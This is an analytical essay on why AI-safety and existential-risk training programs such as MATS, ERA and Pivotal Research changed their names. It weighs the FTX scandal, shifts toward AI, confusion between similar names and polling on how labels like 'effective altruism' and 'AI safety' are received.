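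The ampersand matters because participants were no longer working mainly on theory. Rocket and colleagues reported that about a third of the final projects in summer 2023 involved evaluations or demonstrations of what AI systems can do. About a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behavior. Both usually require experiments on models, and the founders had specifically contrasted such experiments with "alignment theory" in 2021. The ampersand let the organizers describe theory as one part of the program and keep an acronym that people already knew.

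They seem to have made this correction at about the same time as they dropped "SERI". This suggests that both changes were meant to make the name fit the program better, though the timing could be a coincidence.

The second change was to what MATS stands for, from "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" to "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security". The earliest dated use of the new wording appears to be on *MATS Program*, a page that collects posts about the program on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. Kidd last edited the page's text on March 18, 2026. A version that LessWrong dates to December 30, 2024 still has the old wording, as does an advertisement for a round with a deadline of September 12, 2025. The organizers therefore probably introduced the new wording between the autumn of 2025 and March 2026, more than two years after they dropped "SERI".

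They don't appear to have explained this change either, but descriptions of the program suggest why they made it. Until June 2023, Open Philanthropy described MATS as offering mentorship in AI alignment. In November it listed alignment, interpretability and governance. By the summer of 2025, the organizers' call for applications, *Apply to MATS 8.0*, listed alignment, security and governance. The MATS website now describes the program's fields as "AI alignment, transparency, and security", in the same order as the letters A, T and S in its name. "Transparency" is an older word for interpretability, so the new name probably covers subjects that MATS was already teaching.

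"Scholars" was also out of date. The website now calls participants "fellows", and the organizers advertise the program as a research fellowship. To keep the acronym, they needed another word beginning with S, and "security" was already on their list of subjects.

The need to keep the same four letters probably shaped the rest of the new name too. MATS still takes people who work on governance, according to its call for winter 2027, but the acronym has no letter for "governance". The choice of "security" doesn't seem to reflect Kidd's own enthusiasm either. When Haimes asked him what was overhyped in AI safety, he answered "security and governance or something", and added that the market would provide most of the security work. This was an offhand reply in a quick round of questions, but it's odd coming from the head of an organization that had just put "security" in its name or was about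 to.

MATS is a better example than ERA of an old acronym with a new meaning. The change needed no legal step because the charity's name, MATS Research, contains only the letters. MATS's newsletter page still uses "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research, the new name appears at a web address that still contains "seri-mats". Participants have begun to use the new name. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, an October 2026 paper on detecting hidden AI computing, two of the authors thank the "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security (MATS) programme".

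The words replaced in this second change referred to neither existential risk nor effective altruism, so the change is not evidence of a retreat from either. It may still have made the program easier to explain to outsiders, because a security engineer can tell from the new name that the program might suit them, which the old name might not have made clear.

### SERI kept its name

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) kept its own name. It held a symposium under that name in 2025, on how global risks interact with the policies meant to reduce them, and titled its 2026 symposium "Emerging Technologies & Existential Risk".

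The 2026 program covered AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, a much wider range than MATS has ever covered. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO; and Colin Kahl, a former senior official at the US Defense Department. Others came from RAND, a policy research organization, and from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. People with mainstream careers in security policy were evidently willing to take part despite the words "existential risk".

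An alarming name probably does less harm to a university initiative like SERI than to a young charity, because Stanford's reputation reassures people who might otherwise be put off. MATS lost that reassurance when it left SERI. Its organizers could have chosen a new name that mentioned existential risk, but they kept "MATS", which was short and already familiar to researchers.

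## Why did the Cambridge and Swiss existential-risk programs take new names?

The Cambridge program changed its name twice. In December 2022 Nandini Shiralkar turned the research fellowship of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) into a separate project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), and gave practical reasons for the new name. By March 2024 ERA was using only the letters, and nobody there seems to have explained that change in public. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) became Pivotal Research in the spring of 2024. The only reason its organizers gave was that they no longer worked only in Switzerland.

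### CERI splits in two

By late 2022, CERI was supporting several projects. Students ran some of them alone, including an introductory course on existential risks, while students and full-time organizers ran the fellowship together. Under the plan in *Announcing ERA*, the student group kept local projects such as HackX, and ERA took over the fellowship from 2023.

The split alone made a second name useful, because CERI was going to continue and people would have mistaken a fellowship with the same name for the student group's project. Shiralkar didn't give this as a reason, but Effective Altruism Cambridge had the same problem while its student group and company shared a name.

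In a July 2023 post, ERA introduced itself as "previously known as CERI" and gave 2021 as the year it began. That makes the spin-off sound like a simple change of name and leaves out the student group that still had the old name. The EA Forum entry on ERA is more exact, describing ERA as formerly "the research fellowship side" of CERI. The difference hardly mattered to the fellows, because the founder, the city and the time of year stayed the same.

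### The case for "ERA"

Shiralkar's first reason was that the names of the -ERI groups were "just very confusing", and that her team spent time explaining which one they were. This is plausible, since CERI (pronounced "kerry", according to the EA Forum entry) differs by one letter from both CHERI and SERI. All three ran summer research programs for students, often for the same students. In *July 2021*, Bergal (2021) explained that the Long-Term Future Fund paid for four extra places at CHERI that summer because other summer programs had run out of room and had referred the students there.

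CHERI's founders modeled it on similar initiatives in the United States and Britain, according to an automated summary of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative's *Goals* (2021). The similar name probably helped at first, since students who knew SERI could guess what CHERI did. By the end of 2022, when Shiralkar could name five such groups, the similar name was no longer an advantage.

She also hoped to "reach a different subset of our target demographic", but didn't say who they were. They may have been students elsewhere who thought CERI was a University of Cambridge club. The new full name still contained the words "existential risk", so she is unlikely to have meant people who disliked those words, unless she expected them to see only the acronym.

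Her last reason was that "ERA" was short and catchy and had "very positive connotations". She punned on the name in the same post ("Time for a new ERA!"), and the team was still making similar puns years later.

The argument about confusion is the strongest of these, because anyone could check it against the list of groups. But it only explains why the new name shouldn't end in "-ERI". Almost any other name would have solved the problem, including one without "existential risk". The founders chose to keep that phrase and move it to the front, dropping "Cambridge" and replacing "Initiative" with "Alliance". What they wrote at the time also shows that they weren't trying to get away from the phrase. Shiralkar gave ERA's mission in the same post as reducing "the probability of an existential catastrophe". Three months later, ERA's first call for applications (ERA, 2023) advertised a fellowship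 "focused on existential risk mitigation".

The new acronym made it easier for ERA's organizers to drop "existential risk" from their name later. They didn't need to find a new name because "era" is an ordinary English word that works by itself, unlike "CERI", which means nothing to a stranger until someone spells it out.

### The loss of "Cambridge"

One reader of the announcement would have kept "Cambridge" in the name "to maintain the prestige". The reader thought that effective altruists tended to underrate prestige, and that it seemed more important than avoiding some confusion over names.

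In its reply, ERA added a reason that wasn't in the post. The team wanted to be free to change the program's direction, for example by running a similar one in another location, and a name without "Cambridge" suited that better. They saw losing the university city's name as a drawback but judged that the benefits were greater. They also noted that the 2023 program would still be called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship.

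The objection was reasonable for this program, because more than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates, and a famous place name on a CV helps an undergraduate more than it helps an established researcher. But fellows put the fellowship's name on their CVs, and ERA kept "Cambridge" in that name. ERA's *About the Fellowship* calls the winter 2027 program the "Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship". That program will also take place in Cambridge, so ERA has not yet needed the freedom to move its main fellowship elsewhere.

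The number of applicants hardly changed. A commenter on the announcement, citing a survey of former fellows, said there were 650 applications for 24 places in 2022. Trinity College, Cambridge reported more than 600 in 2023, under the new name. The comparison is rough because ERA was revising its application form between the two rounds, and it is unclear from the totals whether a different kind of person applied. Still, the similar totals make it unlikely that the new name put off a large share of applicants or attracted many new ones.

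### How the full name disappeared

ERA's second name change was much quieter, and its date is less certain. The organizers dropped the full name, Existential Risks Alliance, sometime between the summer of 2023 and March 2024. ERA's call for applications to the 2023 fellowship and Trinity College's article about that summer's fellows both used the full name. On March 11, 2024, the organizers introduced themselves as "ERA (formerly Existential Risks Alliance)" in *Announcing the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2024*.

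The organizers also misstated their own former name, which was "Existential Risk Alliance", without the "s". The same mistake appears in Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship*, the original description of a grant from January 2024. Perhaps few people had used the full name often enough to remember it.

The funders' records confirm the change but offer little help in dating it. Open Philanthropy's original description of the January 2024 grant gives only the long name. Good Ventures' later version has "Existential Risks Alliance (now ERA)" and a note that the amount was updated in April 2025. Open Philanthropy's page for the January 2023 grant has the same two additions. Its staff may have added "now ERA" when they updated the amounts, more than a year after ERA began calling the long name a former one.

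"ERA:AI" is the name of a fellowship, and "ERA" is the organization that runs it. The distinction mattered little in 2024, when ERA ran one program a year. According to ERA, it now runs at least five, including a fellowship on AI and biosecurity and a residency on the security of advanced AI, so applicants can tell the programs apart by the endings of their names.

On its website for the summer of 2024, ERA described its aim as reducing risks "in an ERA of transformative artificial intelligence", using its acronym as an ordinary word. C2D3's *ERA*, a 2026 advertisement on a University of Cambridge site, repeats the pun in the line "Building talent for an ERA of AI safety & Governance research".

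### A narrower subject

The March 2024 post also announced a narrower focus, which may explain the new name. Earlier fellows had worked on biosecurity, climate change, nuclear war, AI and questions that cut across these fields. In 2024 ERA would accept only projects on AI safety and governance. If it had kept the name Existential Risk Alliance, people with nuclear or climate projects would have kept applying, and ERA would have had to turn them away.

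When a former associate director asked about the new subject in the comments, the organizers cited the AI research groups nearby and the success of fellows who had worked on AI. They didn't mention the name. Of the six former fellows whose stories ERA had highlighted, four had gone on to further AI safety projects.

The former associate director wasn't convinced by ERA's reasons for specializing in AI. ERA had taken more fellows in AI than in other fields, the AI fellows had been more senior on average, and jobs in AI safety had been opening up faster, so their success didn't show that ERA was better at training them. The research groups had also been in Cambridge for years. The same commenter saw "something interesting" in this change by an organization once called the Existential Risk Alliance. A former research manager for climate change thought that Cambridge's real advantage was having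 people from many fields in one place, and that London might suit an AI governance program better. Even if they were right that ERA's reasons for specializing were weak, the decision could still have made the old name unsuitable.

The change of subject only partly explains the new name, though. AI is one of the existential risks, so the old name had become too broad but was still accurate. ERA also continued to work with the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which has kept those words in its name. The organizers haven't brought the old name back, even though ERA has now returned to biosecurity, at least where it overlaps with AI, and the broad name would fit better than it did in 2024.

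An apparent change to a post's title is a small sign that someone at ERA had come to dislike the phrase "existential risk" itself. The EA Forum entry, which a volunteer last edited in December 2023, lists Shiralkar's post from that July as "Insights of an ERA: Impactful Existential Risk Research & Talent Development". The post is now called "Insights of an ERA: Impactful Research & Talent Development". Unless the volunteer copied the title wrongly, someone removed "Existential Risk" from it after publication. The post's first sentence still gives ERA's mission as "to grow the field of existential risk (x-risk) research".

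The organizers may have wanted the words out of titles and headings, where strangers see them first, but not minded them elsewhere. The March 2024 post fits this reading because it uses "X-risk/GCRs" in a footnote, which suggests the University of Chicago's summer fellowship on existential risk for anyone interested in such risks outside AI. ERA's website for the same summer used "existential risk" only in the name of the Cambridge research center. By August 2025, ERA was writing about "catastrophic risks from frontier AI".

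ERA's long name, "Existential Risk Alliance", is still easy to find. It remains the title of ERA's entry on the EA Forum, and Trinity College has left it in its article. A recent advertisement for ERA's summer 2026 program on Plan Canada's Youth Hub also uses it as a heading. Either the site's staff took the name from an older source or someone at ERA still enters it on forms. Dropping the words "existential risk" can affect first impressions but can't hide much, because an applicant who searches for the organization will probably see them within a few minutes.

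### CHERI moves to London

CHERI's organizers emphasized Switzerland when they advertised their 2023 fellowship. CHERI (2023) offered eight weeks in Geneva, with an office among policy organizations, access to the United Nations library and a "breathtaking Swiss landscape". The contact email address ended in "xrisk.ch", which, like the program's name, included both the country and the subject.

The organizers were still using the old name in early 2024, when Tilman Räuker advertised for research managers to work at "the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI)", with a deadline of February 23. On April 3 Tobias Häberli, previously CHERI's program director, announced that the organization was now Pivotal Research and that he and Räuker would be its co-directors. In an EA Forum advertisement for an operations manager, with a deadline two weeks after his announcement, the organization appeared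 as "Pivotal Research (previously known as CHERI)".

*Announcing the Pivotal Research Fellowship* gives a reason for the new name and also lists London as the planned location of the 2024 fellowship, which supports that reason. A Swiss initiative with a fellowship in London would have puzzled applicants.

When a reader asked why the program had left Switzerland, the organizers replied that the fellowship had moved but the rest of the organization had not. Their main reason for the move was that few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. In London the fellows would share an office building, LISA, with BlueDot Impact, the research group Apollo Research and part of MATS. Access to mentors mattered less, since most fellows would talk to their mentors online.

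The reader had also mentioned two drawbacks of moving: a London fellowship would be harder to distinguish from ERA and MATS, and continental Europe had fewer such programs. The organizers largely agreed. But they had learned from earlier rounds that a summer fellowship is a poor way to build a new research center, because it lasts only a few weeks and most people leave afterwards. They were still considering other projects away from the established centers. Pivotal has kept to its decision to move the fellowship, and in 2026 it was advertising a nine-week program at LISA.

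### What happened to "existential risk"

The organizers may have dropped the rest of the old name partly because it wouldn't have worked without "Swiss". The organization would have been the Existential Risk Initiative, or ERI, the part all the groups' acronyms shared, and that would have made the confusion Shiralkar complained about worse. The organizers could have put another word in front, but once they had to drop "Swiss", a completely new name was an obvious choice.

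The organizers were also using "existential risk" less by then. In 2023 they advertised a fellowship in "global catastrophic risk research", although they asked for applicants with a real interest in "mitigating existential risks". The April 2024 announcement uses "GCR" throughout and "existential" only in the old name. But the organizers did not drop the word entirely. The day after the announcement, Häberli rewrote the organization's EA Forum entry, *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*, and the new text mentions people who want to help in "reducing existential threats".

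The organizers did not explain why they chose "Pivotal", which refers to neither a place nor a subject. They may have valued the vagueness, since they said they wanted to carry out "various projects" and the name would fit any of them. A commenter pointed out that a contest already had the name, much as readers of BlueDot's announcement had pointed out another BlueDot.

The reason they gave is enough to explain a name change in spring 2024. It doesn't show whether they were also glad to drop "existential risk", because any completely new name would have removed that phrase.

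### The tie to Effective Altruism Switzerland

CHERI began in 2021 as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, a national group formed by merging the Geneva and Zurich groups. Bergal described it that year as the national group's "new Swiss Existential Risk Initiative". It later became a separate organization, but neither organization appears to have published the date.

CHERI's tie to Effective Altruism Switzerland had loosened by 2023. CHERI's call for applications that March didn't mention the group. Open Philanthropy then recommended two grants to CHERI under CHERI's own name, and dates this support to May 2023 in its description of a later grant to Pivotal. It separately lists a grant to Effective Altruism Switzerland for a shared office in Zurich, so it evidently saw two organizations with different work. This doesn't prove that they were legally separate, because a grant page may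 name a project and omit the organization that holds its money. ERA received a grant under its own name in January 2023, a month after calling itself a "non-profit project".

The edit history of the EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* shows that on April 4, 2024, Häberli replaced the description of CHERI as "a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland" with "an organization". This is the clearest date by which CHERI's tie to Effective Altruism Switzerland had ended, at least as Pivotal's leaders saw it. The tie may have ended much earlier, since the old text relied on a 2021 web page and nobody may have thought to update it until the name changed.

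EA Switzerland and Pivotal remained on good terms. In its 2024 strategy, EA Switzerland named Pivotal as an example of the "groups and subgroups that are aligned with our beliefs" that it supported, alongside local AI safety groups and projects on alternative proteins. Pivotal therefore seems more like an ally than a department of EA Switzerland, although the word "subgroups" leaves some doubt.

CHERI therefore separated from its parent, Effective Altruism Switzerland, between the summer of 2021 and April 2024, quite possibly before May 2023. If it left that early, it kept its name for about another year. Unlike at MATS, the separation can't explain the new name, because CHERI's name had never mentioned its parent.

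### A place, a risk label or a parent

| Change | Date | Place | Risk label | Parent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERI Fellowship to Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) | December 2022 | "Cambridge" left the organization's name but stayed in the fellowship's | Kept | Left CERI, which carried on as a student group |
| Existential Risk Alliance to ERA | Between summer 2023 and March 2024 | No change | Dropped | No parent to leave |
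| CHERI to Pivotal Research | By April 3, 2024 | "Swiss" dropped as the fellowship moved to London | Dropped | Left Effective Altruism Switzerland, on an unknown date |

None of the old names contained the words "effective altruism", so anyone who counts ERA and Pivotal among the organizations that dropped the movement's name is treating "existential risk" as a substitute for it.

ERA's second name change is the best evidence of attitudes to the phrase "Existential Risk". CHERI and SERI MATS each dropped a place and a risk label together, and the organizers had a good reason to drop the place. ERA stayed in Cambridge, had already left its parent and kept the same three letters, so it gave up only the phrase. Its move to AI is a plausible reason, but a wish to avoid the phrase would also explain both the change and the edited title.

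ERA's and Pivotal's name changes probably weren't independent decisions. Räuker managed technical AI safety research at ERA before becoming co-director of Pivotal, and he was already recruiting for CHERI in the weeks before ERA first called its long name a former name. He may have taken the idea of renaming from one program to the other. Or organizers across this small field may have begun to prefer milder names, in which case neither program needed to get the idea from the other.

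## Was escaping a damaged reputation the motive?

The FTX scandal can't explain BlueDot's choice of name, because the team was already discussing that name before FTX failed. The dates don't show whether the scandal influenced the names of MATS, ERA and Pivotal. No organizer of the four programs appears to have said publicly that they dropped a label because it had become disreputable, although people who ran or funded similar work did discuss the reputational damage. Organizers had other possible motives, including independence from a parent organization, a narrower focus, a clearer name and a wider audience.

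### The dates

The table lists the training programs with other organizations in or near the effective altruism movement. The Center on Long-Term Risk researches how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. The Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago runs a summer research fellowship. Arcadia Impact supports student groups in London, and Consultants for Impact helps business consultants find work that does more good. Open Philanthropy, which has funded all four training programs, appears twice because it renamed one of its grant programs before it renamed itself.

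| Old name | New name | Date | Under discussion before November 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Foundation and Foundational Research Institute | Center on Long-Term Risk | March 6, 2020 | Yes, and already in use |
| EA Cambridge's course team | BlueDot Impact | Founded August 2022, announced December 2022 | Yes; alternatives from summer 2021, this name by August or September 2022 |
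| Chicago School of Existential Risk | Existential Risk Laboratory | After June 2022, probably by May 2023 | Not known |
| CERI's research fellowship | Existential Risk Alliance | December 13, 2022 | Not known |
| SERI MATS | MATS | Between spring and October 2023 | Not known |
| Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), a program of Open Philanthropy | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | Between spring 2023 and early 2024 | Not known |
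| London Effective Altruism Hub | Arcadia Impact | Announced January 4, 2024 | Not known |
| Existential Risk Alliance | ERA | Between summer 2023 and March 2024 | Unlikely, since the long name dates from December 2022 |
| Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) | Pivotal Research | By April 3, 2024 | Not known |
| Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC | Meridian Impact CIC | May 8, 2024 | Not known |
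| Effective Altruism Consulting Network | Consultants for Impact | 2024 | Not known |
| Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | November 18, 2025 | No |
| ML Alignment & Theory Scholars | Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security (MATS) | Between autumn 2025 and March 2026 | Not known |

BlueDot made the choice too early for FTX to have been the reason, but reputation could still have been a motive. People in the movement had complained about the words "effective altruism" for years before anyone associated them with fraud.

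The other training programs changed their names after FTX's bankruptcy, which is consistent with FTX being the cause. But interest in AI also grew greatly in the same period, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *Update on cause area focus working group* (2023), an Open Philanthropy employee gave three reasons why eight senior people from the movement's funders and organizations discussed whether the movement should do less outreach under its own name: FTX, rapid progress in AI, and the growing acceptance of worries about AI's risks. A program that wanted a reputation for AI safety therefore had a new reason to change its name in 2023, regardless of FTX.

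A long delay after the scandal isn't strong evidence against a connection either, because renaming an organization takes time. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy's leaders debated whether to change its name, and they announced the new one nine months later, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Organizers who decided in mid-2023 that their old name had become a burden might easily have announced a new one in spring 2024.

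Most of the changes fall between December 2022 and the end of 2024. That timing looks suspicious, but it may partly reflect the organizations' age, since several began in 2021 or 2022 and young organizations often replace names that no longer fit. The table also leaves out organizations that kept their names, so it doesn't show what share of the field changed them.

### The case against the name before FTX

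Jonas Vollmer, who ran Effective Altruism Funds, a group of charitable funds, made the most detailed early complaint about the name in *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"* (2021). He wrote that it sounded arrogant to some people, since anyone who calls themselves an altruist seems to claim moral superiority. The word "effective" could offend too. During a ballot initiative in Zurich, city officials asked Vollmer, unprompted, why he considered them "ineffective".

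Vollmer also thought the name sounded like a strong personal identity, which made it hard for people to agree with the ideas without joining the group. At a 2019 meeting of the movement's leaders, about half the participants said they didn't identify as effective altruists. The name also suggested a social movement rather than a research or policy project, and many people didn't know what "altruism" meant. If it put off academics, professionals and policymakers, it might limit the movement's growth. Vollmer suggested that organizations with "effective altruism" in their names consider emphasizing particular ideas and causes instead, and was interested in renaming EA Funds partly for these reasons.

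He admitted that he was relying on intuition and anecdotes, and said he would trust a well-run survey more. One supporter pointed out that people inside the movement are those the name did not repel, so their comfort with it is weak evidence about the people who stayed away.

The supporter preferred "global priorities" and said that the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford, was going to be called the "EA Institute" until its founders needed a more academically respectable name. If that account is right, people close to the movement were avoiding its name to seem more respectable years before FTX failed.

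Others disliked the alternative, "global priorities." A commenter who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism's American branch said that staff there had considered the term in 2015 and decided against it, partly because it might attract people who wanted power. Another thought that claiming to work out the world's priorities sounded just as arrogant. Neither objection would apply to an organization that taught a course on AI safety, which could name itself after its subject.

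BlueDot's Dewi Erwan began thinking about other names in the summer of 2021, a few months after this discussion. Nothing he wrote shows that he had read it, but the argument that "effective altruism" was a poor label for professional work had already appeared on the forum he and his colleagues used, and it didn't depend on any scandal.

### An organization that dropped the name in 2020

The Effective Altruism Foundation began by coordinating the effective altruism movement in German-speaking countries. In March 2020 it replaced both its own brand and the name of its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute, with a single name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR (2020) explained its reasons at some length.

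The Effective Altruism Foundation's staff had handed their community-building work to others in 2018, so the name no longer described what they did. They had also moved to London, where people could easily confuse the foundation with the Centre for Effective Altruism. They found "Foundational Research Institute" grandiose for a small group and awkward in Britain, where the law restricts the use of "institute". To save effort, they kept "Effective Altruism Foundation" as the name of their legal entities, which they would hardly have done if they had found the words embarrassing.

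They did care how a name sounded to outsiders. They searched a list of more than 600 ideas for a name that would be understandable, short and "respectable (including in academia)". Although reducing suffering was their main purpose, they put the word "suffering" in the tagline and mission statement rather than the name, because academics and others outside the movement tended to associate it with direct charity or activism. ERA's organizers may have treated "existential risk" similarly in 2024.

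CLR's explanation makes the later ones more believable. A change of work, a move to another city and confusion with similar organizations were enough for one group to drop the name "effective altruism" when the movement had no major scandal to escape. BlueDot, ERA and Pivotal gave similar reasons. The comparison can't show that these were their only reasons, since an organization that also wanted to escape a damaged reputation could have given them too.

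### Consultants for Impact and Arcadia Impact

The Effective Altruism Consulting Network started in 2019 and set up workplace groups at consulting firms such as McKinsey and Bain. When it became Consultants for Impact in 2024, its staff wrote that the new name would give them "greater brand independence and control" and look more professional. They also wanted to reflect "diverse philosophical frameworks", of which effective altruism was one. None of the four training programs said so directly that it wanted a brand separate from the movement's.

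One reader objected that the post seemed to imply that "EA is a toxic brand" and that the staff had removed it to avoid the association. The reader wrote that the movement's people, values and even language were still all over the new website, but the phrase "effective altruism" hardly appeared. The reader stopped short of calling this misleading, because consultants could find the connection with a search engine. The reader worried more that moderate people would drop the label one by one until only the most committed and eccentric still used it, which the reader thought would damage the movement for little benefit if everyone's values stayed the same.

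In reply, a staff member said that the network had begun as a way to introduce consultants to effective altruism, but had become a service that helped organizations hire and consultants find useful jobs. The new name described that work and gave a "broader entry point". Another reader had asked whether the organization would really run anything based on ideas from outside effective altruism. The staff were looking at ikigai, a Japanese idea about what makes life worthwhile, and at the psychology of absorption in one's work, but they still expected to agree with 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organization, about most causes and jobs.

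The reply gave a good reason for a new name but didn't deny that the old one had become a liability. "Brand independence" is also hard to separate from reputation. An organization named after a movement gains and loses standing with it, so wanting to end that dependence makes most sense when losses seem likely.

London Effective Altruism Hub announced in January 2024 that it had "recently rebranded" as Arcadia Impact, but gave no reason. The first project it described was its support for effective altruism groups at four London universities, and it was advertising for someone to lead that work. It also kept its old initials in the name of its office, the LEAH Coworking Space. This openness is only modest evidence against a reputational motive, because the staff were writing on the EA Forum, where a link to the movement does no harm.

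The hub may have changed its name because its work had changed. Good Ventures' *London Effective Altruism Hub* describes a November 2022 grant for effective altruism groups and an office for people working on related projects. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact — University Group Support* gives the purpose as "effective altruism and AI safety groups". The staff ran the AI safety part as Safe AI London and advertised it directly to students on technical courses. An organization with two kinds of student group might well want a parent name that wasn't tied to either. Most students would have seen the groups' own names first, so "Arcadia" can't have done much to hide effective altruism from them.

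### Organizations that kept "existential risk"

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which had handled money for SERI and MATS, never changed its name. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $380,800 to BERI and the University of Chicago for the university's Existential Risk Laboratory. According to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*, the money came from a call for work on the risks of transformative AI, so having "existential risk" in their names did not prevent BERI and the laboratory from getting AI safety funding.

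The Chicago program is the more useful comparison because its organizers did change its name. In June 2022 Open Philanthropy was funding it as the Chicago School of Existential Risk. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program*, which covers a grant from May 2023, uses the new name and lists the old one as a former name. The organizers dropped "Chicago School" and moved "Existential Risk" to the front. Nandini Shiralkar also put the phrase first when she named the Existential Risk Alliance in December 2022. In both cases the organizers could easily have dropped the phrase at about the time of the FTX scandal, but didn't.

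Universities elsewhere still use the term "existential risk." Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) discusses the Chicago laboratory and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk together. Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Cambridge center in 2012. Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded the Chicago laboratory, told the magazine that physicists have "a moral responsibility to engage with potentially catastrophic risks" that come from scientific advances.

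These cases make it unlikely that organizations were generally abandoning the term "existential risk". They are weaker evidence about what a small training charity would do, because such a charity lacks a university's reputation, and BERI mainly deals with researchers who already know what it does. They also provide little evidence about the phrase "effective altruism", which none of these organizations had in its name.

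### What organizers and funders said about reputation

*AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) contains the most direct statement by an organizer ("CB" stands for community building). It argues for putting more effort into AI safety groups and less into effective altruism groups, partly because the reputation of effective altruism's community and name "has (justifiably) taken a big hit". The organizer had run both SERI and Stanford's effective altruism student group, and had then helped set up the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports AI safety work in and around Harvard and MIT.

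But the same organizer added that the scandals had affected top university students' opinions much less than expected, and that most students saw the FTX crash as an example of cryptocurrency "being crazy/fake". The organizer also cited a survey in which only 20% of people who had heard of effective altruism had heard of FTX. This account of students' views is one person's impression, but the organizer had spent that year recruiting students and, when arguing for the AI safety label, had little reason to play down the damage.

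The organizer put more weight on who applied. At MIT, AI safety programs drew about five times as many applications as effective altruism programs, with similar amounts of advertising. About two dozen students who had excelled in international science and mathematics contests or had substantial research experience joined the AI safety programs, but very few joined the effective altruism programs. The pattern was roughly similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge. Graduate students and professors also responded better to AI safety groups than to groups focused on effective altruism or existential risk.

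These figures compare different programs, so they can't isolate the effect of a name. A machine learning student may prefer eight weeks on AI to eight weeks on charity and moral philosophy, whatever the programs are called. A proper test would advertise the same AI course to similar students under two names. BlueDot's main course already had "AGI Safety" in its title when EA Cambridge ran it, so the founders couldn't have expected a fivefold increase just from renaming the host.

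*Branding AI Safety Groups*, a guide for organizers, came closer to making that comparison. Its author had started an effective altruism group at a Chilean university and had also run an AI safety group. The guide mentions a "big jump in applications" at groups that replaced effective altruism branding with AI safety branding. It also describes a case, loosely based on real events, in which a city's effective altruism group advertised an AI course and got applications only from its own members. The author thought such advertising failed because nothing in it appealed to technical people, and advised groups not to hide their link to the movement. When a reader asked for data, the author said that most of the advice was based on anecdotes and marketing knowledge, and that groups should try randomized tests.

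This argument about audiences is probably older than the scandal. *AI Safety University Groups* recommended such groups partly because they attracted people whom effective altruism groups "wouldn't have reached". It also suggested that busy organizers advertise an online program run by EA Cambridge, so it probably dates from before that team became BlueDot.

The best record of what senior people thought of the damage comes from a working group that Open Philanthropy convened in March 2023. Its eight members included Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, Max Dalton of the Centre for Effective Altruism and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement. They gathered a little evidence on how key audiences saw effective altruism after FTX, then answered an anonymous survey. They rated the damage to the brand at 4.5 on average, on a scale where 0 meant none, 5 moderate and 10 catastrophic,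 and nobody went above 6.

They didn't want to abandon the name. They rated their agreement that the movement should "taboo" the term "effective altruism" between 0 and 3 out of 10, and only three of the eight thought the EA Forum should be renamed. But nearly all wanted to spend relatively more on outreach about particular causes, and seven thought it best to avoid big media campaigns about effective altruism for now. Six agreed that much of the movement's outreach understated how much concern about existential risk motivated it, and that this was a problem. Dropping the words "existential risk" from more programs would have made that problem worse.

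Open Philanthropy expected to move its own spending in the same direction, and had started to do so before the group met. This gave programs another possible reason to present themselves as AI safety organizations, since their main funder increasingly wanted to fund work on specific causes. There is no evidence that MATS, ERA or Pivotal chose a name to please the funder, and a program with an effective altruism name could still get money, as the London grant of November 2023 shows.

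### How the public responds to the labels

Rethink Priorities has tested several of these labels on the public. In one experiment, it split about 2,100 American adults into three roughly equal groups. One group saw only terms, such as "effective altruism" and "existential risk reduction". The second saw only descriptions of the terms' meanings, and the third saw both. People rated each item on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal", and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

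Most terms scored noticeably lower alone than with a description. The drop seemed to come from more people giving neutral answers, probably because they couldn't tell what the term meant. "Effective giving" and "high impact giving", which are easier to understand, scored well without a description. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" scored just below them, while "existential security" scored rather poorly. "Longtermism", the view that influencing the far future for the better is a key moral priority, scored lowest in every version.

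The experiment gave "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" the same description. Rethink Priorities singled out "global catastrophic risk reduction" as relatively well liked and made no similar comment about "existential risk reduction", though people preferred the latter to "longtermism". This mildly supports CHERI's growing use of "GCR".

In a second experiment, about 1,200 British adults all saw both names and descriptions. "AI safety" averaged 6.00 out of 7 and "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95, with "pandemic preparedness" close behind. "Effective altruism", "effective giving" and "climate change action" each averaged around 5.65, and "longtermism" averaged 4.75. The differences among the leading labels are small. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 61% of people would rate "AI safety" above "effective giving", where 50% would mean no difference.

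Two years after FTX collapsed, people who read a description of effective altruism liked it about as much as action on climate change. These results don't suggest that the public found it repellent. Awareness of the movement was also low in Rethink Priorities' tracking survey of American adults, so most people who saw the name on a poster would have had no scandal to associate with it. The name's main weakness with this audience was that it meant little to them.

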